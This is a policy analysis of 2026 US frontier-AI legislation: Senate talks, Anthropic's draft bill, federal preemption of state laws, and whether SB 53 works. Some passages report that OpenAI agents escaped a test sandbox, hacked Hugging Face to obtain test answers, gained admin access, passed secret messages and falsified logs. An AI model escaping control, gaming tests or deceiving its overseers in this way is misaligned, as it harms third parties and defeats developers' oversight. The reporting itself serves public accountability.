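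These thresholds resemble California's, but SB 53 uses them to define which dangers a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may step in. Under the draft, officials could not block a model that was about to cause $500 million in damage.

Even above the threshold, the Commerce Department would need a court order. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Judges often give some weight to an agency's technical findings, but here a judge with no training in AI would have to settle a dispute between the government's experts and the developer's, possibly within days.

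The court would also have to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not issuing one. This omission probably matters less than it sounds, because the government would already have had to prove an imminent catastrophe. But it still gives the developer's lawyers an extra argument with no equivalent for the government.

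Requiring a court order protects companies from an official who wants to punish them. Such an official could describe almost any powerful model as an imminent risk, but a judge would at least ask for evidence. Under FRONTIER, by contrast, the Secretary could suspend a model first, then hold the hearing and decide the outcome. A compromise would let the Secretary issue an order lasting perhaps two weeks and require a judge's approval to extend it. That would stop a dangerous model immediately without letting one official block it for months.

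Critics also attacked the rules for evaluators in Anthropic's draft. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. Evaluators could certify themselves and then register, whereas FRONTIER's evaluators would need a federal licence, though they would probably also take developers' money. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This is hard to dispute, because a developer that disliked a strict evaluator could hire a lenient one, and the department could not set standards that excluded lenient evaluators.

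The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim says it went beyond FRONTIER by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. If so, it would have ruled out the emergency orders in California's AB 1, which legislators introduced seven weeks later. Anthropic helps fund Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption, so the draft is also at odds with the company's political giving.

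Hashim says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research, all important subjects after the summer of 2026. But the Commerce Department still couldn't define what counts as a safe model, even if a company wrote a good containment plan under the draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

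Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. In the remarks Hashim reports, he did not defend the court order or the self-certified evaluators. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after an unpredictable administration had targeted the company. That motive explains the draft better than a wish to avoid regulation, which would not have required writing a bill, but it doesn't make the draft good policy for everyone else.

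### What would have satisfied the advocates?

A coalition of 20 advocacy groups had told Senate leaders on September 16 the minimum they would accept. They wanted the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards, and they wanted advanced models to be independently evaluated before companies used them internally as well as before release. They also wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could add to. The groups favoured whistleblower protections and rules on children's use of chatbots too, but did not include these in the minimum.

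Cantwell's framework came three weeks later and met most of these demands. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), it has six points and no legislative text. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, would write standards for frontier models and update them as risks changed. Systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would face closer review. The government and private groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance.

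A Democratic aide on the committee suggested dividing the tests by subject. Government experts would handle biological and nuclear weapons, which require national security knowledge, while private testers might check whether an AI agent deceives its operators or escapes from a testing environment. This is a sensible compromise on the question that divided the negotiators. But Cantwell was not part of Thune's talks, and her framework leaves the penalties for later.

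The table compares the main proposals with the coalition's terms.

| Proposal | Binding standards set by government? | Required independent evaluation? | Could states go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks, September 2026 | A duty of "reasonable" care, not yet defined | Government auditors could test products; the senators had not settled who would run the tests | Not on certain catastrophic risks |
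| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | No | Yes, by evaluators who certify themselves | Not on disclosure, evaluation or incident reports |
| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Yes, from NIST | Yes, by government and private testers | No position established |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Only for the contents of safety frameworks | Yes, by licensed private evaluators | Not on transparency, auditing or incident reports |
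| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Yes | Yes, by government evaluators | Yes |

The least the coalition would accept was therefore well beyond what the Senate was negotiating, especially on state laws. Klobuchar would have lost these groups' support if she had given Cruz the preemption he wanted, and accepting their terms would have required Cruz to leave in place what he called the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws.

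### Why did nothing pass?

The best-supported explanation is disagreement over the contents, which Cruz gave as the reason there could be no markup. The senators' statements also show that they differed on testing. The evidence that preemption was to blame is a little weaker. The aides described it as part of the package, and it clearly divided the parties, but none of the aides said it ended the talks. Warner told Raw Story that preemption made sense in the long term under certain conditions, so some Democrats might have accepted it in exchange for strong enough federal rules.

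The short legislative calendar made agreement harder. When the September talks began, the House planned to meet for only one week before the election and the Senate for about three. Even a finished bill would have needed a markup, 60 votes in the Senate and a vote in the House. The lack of time explains why the negotiators couldn't recover after a few bad weeks, but not why Hawley and Blumenthal's bill got no vote in the preceding year.

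Leaders also control much of the calendar. Cruz cancelled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation, according to Stan. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, signalled in September that the House would not act before its six-week recess, though he could have kept members in Washington for a bill he badly wanted. He also warned against smothering innovation.

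House Republicans were not united behind a bill of their own either. In June the Miami Herald reported that Majority Leader Steve Scalise would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Jay Obernolte, FRONTIER's main Republican sponsor. Scalise supported overriding state laws but had not said which ones or for how long.

Trump's opposition is equally well documented, but its effect is harder to prove. On September 14 he said that existing powers were adequate and, in a separate post, called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Rozen took the first remark to mean that he might not sign a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) connects his opposition to the lack of consensus in Congress. It very likely made some difference, since Republican leaders gain little by forcing their members to vote for something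 the president may veto. But Thune told reporters on September 14 that Congress could put guardrails around the most consequential threats without losing the AI race, and the talks continued for at least some time afterwards. Trump's view probably did more to make a deal less worthwhile than to prevent one.

Some Democrats also had a reason to wait, because a party that expects to win can hope for a stricter bill with fewer concessions later. In June, one Democrat told the Miami Herald that his group would have a framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year". No direct evidence shows that Klobuchar reasoned this way, and her public statements all favoured continuing.

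Lobbying is the explanation with the least evidence. Companies had access, since one of Rozen's sources was a lobbyist involved in the negotiations and Anthropic wrote an entire bill, but that doesn't show that a company stopped anything. Politico published Anthropic's draft more than two weeks after the talks had stalled, so the draft can't be blamed for the stall without proof that senators had seen it earlier. Cruz did not mention industry pressure, although a senator who had given in to it probably wouldn't say so.

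The super PAC Leading the Future campaigned for a national framework and against state rules, which is close to Cruz's position, but no statement or advertisement shows that it opposed the duty of care. Politicians may still have feared its money, and that fear could have influenced the negotiations without leaving much evidence.

### What has changed since the election?

Democrats won control of both chambers on November 3. Three days later, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) described plans for bills on independent testing and companies' liability for harm. Lori Trahan, FRONTIER's Democratic sponsor, intends to pursue both. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI.

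Others wanted Congress to act before January. After Axios reported in late November that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their strongest models could not be safely released, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said waiting until the next year was "absolutely indefensible." Mark Kelly of Arizona asked for independent examiners inside the companies, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). The SAFE AI draft and the MONITOR Act followed in the first days of December, too late for either to have much chance of passing before that Congress ended.

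Under the new majority, Republican leaders will no longer decide which bills get a vote, but a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats can't reach those numbers without many Republicans.

Lawmakers could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the one authorising defence spending. Trump could still veto the bill, but he would lose everything else in it too. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, mentioned this route and thought legislation was much more likely than people expected, particularly if a crisis built support. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push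 Congress towards light-touch rules that the administration could accept.

Trump's position has become less predictable. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A bill limited to weapons and loss of control might be consistent with both statements, but one with government standards and licences for every advanced model almost certainly would not.

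Committee hearings don't need his approval. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases where their AI tools had done things the designers did not intend. As the minority party, Democrats could only request this information, but from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to compel the companies' executives to testify.

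## Should a federal law override state AI laws?

A federal law that overrides state AI laws would give developers one set of rules, but it would also restrain the only legislatures that have regulated frontier models so far. Members of Congress have tried and failed several times since 2025 to pass such a law. The case for overriding state laws depends largely on what would replace them, and proposals range from nothing to federal standards that states could exceed. California's and New York's current duties differ but hardly conflict. The argument for a single set of rules is stronger against the bills that California legislators introduced in December 2026, because they would limit how companies build models used nationwide.

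### Why the PACs want this most

The simplest explanation for Leading the Future's focus on national rules is that one act of Congress could spare the network most of its fights over state bills. California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on a single day in December 2026, and other states may follow.

Preemption would also move later fights over AI rules to Congress, where blocking a bill is easy. If Congress overrode state laws in 2027 and the federal rules proved too weak, anyone who wanted stricter ones would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. A company that wants as few rules as possible would therefore gain from preemption even if the same law gave it some new duties. A company that wants one demanding national standard would also ask for preemption, but according to Hashim and Irwin, Leading the Future has supported preemption without such a standard.

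### A moratorium, a ceiling or a floor?

The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, distinguishes permanent preemption, which replaces state laws with federal ones, from a moratorium, which temporarily suspends states' authority, with or without a federal replacement. A federal rule can also be a ceiling, which prevents states from setting stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to.

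If a San Francisco developer's model falsified logs to hide an attempt to copy its own weights, the developer would, from January 2027, have to report this to California and, if New York's act applied, to New York. Under a federal moratorium, neither state could enforce its reporting deadline, and the company could keep the incident to itself. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would remain law, and the states could enforce them again when the moratorium ended.

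If the federal reporting rule were a ceiling, it would replace both states' rules. The company would send one report to the federal government, and California could not adopt AB 1's proposal to cut the deadline to 24 hours. If the rule were a floor, the company would owe the federal report as well as the state ones, and California could still adopt AB 1.

The Center for American Progress offers the Clean Air Act as a model of a federal floor, but only part of the law works that way. States may set tougher limits for factories and power plants, but for new cars only California may write its own standards, with federal permission, and other states may copy them. The car rules are stricter on states partly because manufacturers can't easily build a different car for each one. AI developers have the same difficulty with models, so the Clean Air Act supports a floor for some AI rules and something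 closer to a ceiling for others.

### Two defeats and an executive order

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them into a large budget bill. Senators later tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had clearly lost. Still, the vote shows that few senators were willing to publicly defend a moratorium with no federal rule behind it.

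President Trump revived the idea in November, when he declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but state politicians from both parties objected (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice". In early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defence bill wasn't the best place for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concludes from the two failures that a policy of little or no AI regulation is politically hopeless.

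Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws, and called for legislation to override them. In March 2026, the White House released a draft framework as a template for Congress, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

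The order did not stop the states from regulating frontier models. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, SB 53 took effect on January 1 and companies still had to obey it, and Illinois enacted its audit law that summer. In March, a legal analysis on JD Supra described the result as "managed conflict", in which states keep their authority in theory while federal agencies increasingly insist that existing law is enough.

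### The three-year clause

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 was the first of these attempts to offer substantial frontier safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have preserved laws of general applicability, common law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

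In an explanatory document quoted by Roll Call, Trahan's office said that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized" under the draft. It also conceded that the draft would override AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expected courts to read the draft as overriding state laws well beyond frontier safety. The draft defined development to include setting a model's training objectives, training it and deciding whether it was ready for release. Many laws that appear to regulate a finished product can affect those decisions. Bullock compared them to the California ban on selling meat from certain pigs in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law reserved the regulation of slaughterhouses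 to the federal government, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated them.

A court could apply the same reasoning to a state law that forbids chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. The law nominally regulates a service, but if developers can comply only by retraining the model, it effectively regulates development. Bullock is unsure whether such laws would survive. He is more confident that the draft would have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft was a frontier safety bill and contained no child protections of its own. Obernolte wanted Congress to pass those separately, his spokesperson told The Daily Signal.

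### What the July text would override

In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors replaced that test with three subjects: outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their rules on how people use AI, and their general consumer and civil rights laws.

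The U.S. House text is much narrower, but it still has some serious gaps. FRONTIER's duties begin with models trained on more than 10^26 operations, while its preemption clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, FRONTIER would not require it to publish anything about catastrophic risks, and California could not require it either, even if AB 1 lowered the state's threshold to 10^25. The Under Secretary can only raise the federal threshold, so this gap could grow.

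The part on incident reports is also loosely worded. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not limited to catastrophic ones. A state might therefore be unable to require developers of medical AI to report when their models give patients dangerous advice. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned of this risk to laws protecting patients and consumers. The group's president, Brad Carson, also runs the main PAC network opposed to preemption, but the wording supports his concern.

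Carson's complaint about timing is equally well founded. The bill sets no later date for preemption, so state duties would lapse as soon as it became law. But developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the largest would have even longer to hire a licensed evaluator. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology also criticised plans to remove state laws before their federal replacements exist.

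Another doubt is what "new" means in the bill, which bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that obligations it enacted in 2025 are not new. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, so the argument would probably fail, but Congress could avoid the lawsuit by deleting "new".

The clause would also not block some of the strictest state measures. New York's original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the emergency orders in AB 1 and the computing caps in SB 27 do not concern disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, so states could probably adopt all of them under the July wording.

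| Proposal, and the basis for this account | State rules it would override | What states would keep | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft (wording of the clause and official summary) | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | General laws, common law remedies, rules on use and deployment | Overridden for three years |
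| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (bill text) | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules on use, protection of minors, state purchasing; probably limits on models themselves | Main duties overridden, with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision (press report) | No stronger state laws | Power to exceed the federal rules | Stronger duties survive |
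| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft (sponsors' description) | None that exceed the federal minimum | Power to exceed the federal rules | Stronger duties survive |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 (sponsor's announcement) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Senate talks, September 2026 (accounts from aides; no published text) | Laws on certain AI risks, such as using a model to design weapons | Not established | Probably overridden in part |
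| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 (press reports on the leaked text) | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Child safety and civil rights laws | Main duties overridden |

Anthropic said it would revise its wording, so that row may already be out of date.

### The case for a single rule

The sponsors of the July bill wanted a uniform standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the related economic argument that consistent national standards help innovation.

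History gives this argument some support. The Carnegie Endowment looked at how Congress had handled earlier technologies and found that differences between state laws are not usually enough to justify preemption. The industry must also form a national market in which economies of scale matter more than local choice. Frontier AI fits that description better than almost any other industry, because a developer spends heavily to train one model and then sells it everywhere.

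A state that restricts training decides for the whole country. If California made a company delay a new model, a hospital in Ohio would have to wait for it too, even though Ohio's voters don't elect California's legislators. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce largely to deal with such cases.

The national security argument for a federal law is mostly that the federal government is better equipped to regulate AI. Bullock points out that it has far more technical staff and experience writing complex rules than any state. Illinois's law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but few such standards exist for AI, and the act gives no state agency express power to write them. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" framework, and the state can't demand a better one. Federal officials also know more than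 state officials about the weapons that a model might help someone build, and reports on such dangers are more secure if they go to one agency instead of fifty.

But this is an argument for having a federal law, and Congress could pass one without overriding any state law. The most persuasive reason for a safety advocate to accept preemption is that federal rules may not get enough votes in the Senate without it. Obernolte wanted preemption and Trahan wanted oversight, and neither could get a bipartisan bill without the other.

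### How far do California and New York really conflict?

The California and New York laws do not conflict in the strict sense, because a company can obey both. They cover the same developers and nearly the same risks, so a company can write one safety framework for both states. A company that reports an incident to both states within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's longer one.

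State requirements still overlap. New York calls for an ownership filing and a fee, and Illinois calls for an annual audit. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same core priorities, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so the next few laws may be similar.

If each state's extra paperwork occupied two employees who cost $300,000 a year each, complying with one state's law would cost $600,000 a year, or 0.12% of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. If all 50 states passed such laws, the cost would reach $30 million a year. That would be a serious burden for the smallest company, at 6% of its revenue, but only 0.15% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is therefore mostly about what would happen if many more states passed them, and it applies more to the smaller developers than to the largest.

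California's December bills make the forecast more plausible. If California capped research at 40% of a company's computing power and New York capped it at 30%, the company could obey both by staying under 30%. But New York would then set the pace of AI research for the whole country. This is a stronger objection to state regulation than the cost of paperwork.

The July FRONTIER text targets the wrong state rules. It would override disclosure rules, which companies can follow in several states at once, but would probably leave states free to cap research or suspend models. The June draft would have overridden those limits, and Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

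### The case against

Congress has had many chances to write a national rule. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By then, three states had enacted frontier AI laws.

States have also been quicker to revise their laws. California legislators responded to the incidents of summer 2026 within months by introducing AB 1. They could not have done so if Congress had passed a law modelled on SB 53 that spring and barred states from going further. Moving quickly has its own risks, but a state can correct a bad law without needing 60 votes in the US Senate.

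Carson told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". The draft was weaker than New York's law on incident reports. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident and left out cases where a model deceives its developer, so the falsified logs might not have counted as an incident. The July text fixed both problems, so the complaint that Congress would replace strong rules with weak ones is much less persuasive against the later bill.

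A federal override could still lock in today's rules. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework then available, but judged it harmful on balance because it would block the stronger state laws he expected between 2027 and 2029. The July text sets no time limit on the override. A limit would help because companies that wanted to keep a uniform rule would have to return to Congress and bargain for it.

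The Carnegie Endowment's history suggests that Congress risks less by overriding state laws too late than by overriding them too soon. When states overregulated earlier technologies, Congress was often able to respond quickly. But if a federal law takes away states' authority and proves too weak, the states have no similar remedy.

Congress could reduce the risk by removing state duties one at a time, each only when an equivalent federal duty takes effect. Illinois's audits, for example, would continue until a federal audit replaced them. Bullock thinks most of the AI safety community would support or at least tolerate a clear exchange of this kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups asked the Senate to go further and set a federal minimum that states could exceed, but that would give supporters of uniform rules very little.

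Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to outlast the midterms, though a federal standard may follow. Trump wants a single standard, so the new Democratic majority could offer to support one in exchange for binding safety rules.

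## Would these laws make AI safer, and what would they cost?

Laws that only require disclosure would cost large developers very little, but California's SB 53 has not clearly changed how they behave. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, state officials said the law did not require a report. Developers also often loosen their published safety plans without pointing out the change. Safety standards and licensing could achieve more, but they could delay new models, and a month's delay might cost a company hundreds of times as much as a year of paperwork.

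### The arguments on each side

Supporters disagree about how strict the laws should be, but most would accept something like this:

1. The most capable AI models could cause severe harm, and the danger grows as they improve.
2. Developers will not be careful or open enough by choice, because competition rewards speed and other people would suffer much of the harm.
3. Safety plans, incident reports and outside tests would make developers more careful, or at least tell the government when to step in.
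4. The harm these laws prevent would be worth more than they cost.
5. Governments should therefore pass them.

Brookings, a think tank, makes a modest version of this case for SB 53, which it describes as an attempt to make AI companies publicly accountable after years of voluntary promises.

The case against usually goes like this:

1. The disasters that the laws target have never happened, and nobody knows how likely they are.
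2. Developers already have strong reasons to avoid them, and existing law punishes companies that hurt people.
3. New rules would burden start-ups, protect the largest companies from competition and help China catch up.
4. Legislators who are guessing will probably choose bad rules, which are hard to repeal.
5. Governments should therefore rely on existing law until the evidence improves.

Someone who accepts all of this might still support incident reporting, because it would supply some of the missing evidence. They would find it much harder to justify rules that could delay or block a model.

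### Are the risks still hypothetical?

Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom in 2024 to oppose SB 1047, calling the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Little had happened by then to contradict that description.

That changed in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that about 700 AI agents, acting without human direction, broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

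Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was right that a model could escape its developer's control and attack a stranger. The claim that a model might kill thousands of people is still unproven. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the disasters described in the laws. When Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups told the Senate in September that advanced AI clearly poses "plausibly existential risks", they went further than these incidents can support. But one reason to think a disaster unlikely, that developers could contain their own models, is now much weaker.

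Two of the eight members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna now wants a federal body to regulate the kind of training he blames for the attack, so his remaining objection is mostly to states regulating it.

A law can be worth passing even if a disaster is unlikely. Suppose a disclosure law costs ten developers $4 million a year each, or $40 million in all, and the disaster it targets would do $10 trillion in damage. The law breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by

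$$\frac{\$40\text{ million}}{\$10\text{ trillion}} = 0.000004,$$

or one in 250,000. If delays made a stricter law cost $20 billion a year, it would have to lower the chance by one in 500. The complaint that the risks are speculative therefore has little force against a cheap law and considerably more against an expensive one. But a large enough imaginary disaster would make almost any rule look worthwhile, and even $40 million is too much for a law that changes nothing. Supporters still need some evidence that these laws work.

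### What did companies disclose by choice?

OpenAI disclosed more to the public than the state thought it was required to. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also gave access to outside investigators, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

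But OpenAI chose what the investigators could look at. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, yet it limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the failure. The public learned a lot about what the agents did but much less about the company's own conduct, which matters more for deciding whether it was careless. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to a separate attack on a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

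Disclosure also depends on someone noticing the problem. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to an OpenAI test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A company with weaker security might have missed the attack, and OpenAI might then have had no incident to disclose.

Arnold and Llerena also note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. If two developers each lose control of a model ten times and only one admits it, the honest developer looks more dangerous. KQED pointed out in July that Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed no such failures, but outsiders couldn't tell whether any had happened. These problems strongly suggest that voluntary disclosure is not enough.

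### Why didn't SB 53 require a report?

The mandatory reporting system did no better in this case. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The attack injured nobody, so the only rule that might have applied was the one on models that deceive their developers.

The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour in question. KQED overstates it in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill on a set task, and that nobody appears to have planned for an attack on a real company.

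They also noted in July that the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to Mission Local, METR has since reported that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer.

The remaining condition is that the episode must demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest to satisfy, and the state's decision is defensible on that ground. But the condition defeats much of the purpose of reporting, because a company has to judge how dangerous an episode was before it knows whether to report it, and officials would need the report to check that judgment. New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition, so they probably have the same gap.

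Even a required report might have given California little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to ask follow-up questions and to change the list of reportable events as they learn more. To keep costs down, they would give companies more time to report incidents that don't need an urgent response. Their design seems better than a long list of conditions with a short deadline.

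In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. The change would cover the attack on Hugging Face but might miss an attack on OpenAI itself. The state's complaint alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, which would be at least as worrying if the concern is losing control of a model.

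Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Perhaps it would have, since the bill defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument as they could under SB 53. The bill's annual outside audits would probably have made more difference, because an auditor might have asked about the irregular activity in May.

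### Has California enforced its law?

Nobody outside government can say how many incident reports California has received, because the reports are confidential and the first public summary is not due until 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Large developers have published safety frameworks. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, posted one before the law took effect. Whether companies follow their frameworks is much harder to establish. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. A framework's wording matters a great deal in such cases, because a company breaks SB 53's rule on following its framework only if it fails to do something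 the framework clearly promised.

Developers also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They usually do this every three months, but a developer may set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what such disclosures should contain. They suggest covering a model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and who oversees it. Until the state asks for similar details, two developers could send very different summaries and both comply.

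Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. But an unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another statute, so the suit could still rely partly on SB 53.

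Both sides can cite the lawsuit. Opponents can point out that California had laws against careless and misleading companies long before it regulated frontier models. Supporters can reply that the state used those laws only after an attack, and had trouble getting information even then. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is accurate, existing law would work much better alongside a good reporting rule.

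Whistleblowers might fill some of the gaps, and ARI expected enforcement of SB 53 to depend partly on them. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects. Employees outside that group may decide that giving a warning is not worth the risk.

### Do published safety plans change what companies do?

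A safety plan is useful only if people can tell what it promises and notice when the promises change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. Companies gave some explanation for eight of those revisions, and Zhu checked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn what had changed.

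Companies' explanations failed to properly identify 64% of the material changes to their plans. The figure falls to 30% if a general mention of the subject counts. For example, Google DeepMind's plan once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as one case of dangerous acceleration in AI research. The revised plan refers only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

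Among existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to a companion document or a non-binding section. Companies announced these changes less often than they announced improvements. But the 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and with those included, slightly under half of all the changes weakened a commitment. Weakening a commitment can also be sensible if it turned out to be pointless.

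SB 53's duty to justify changes does not seem to have made them easier to see so far. The explanations failed to identify 60% of changes in revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in those completed afterwards. With only eight revisions, the difference could easily be chance. Language models also did much of the study's coding, and no second person checked it independently.

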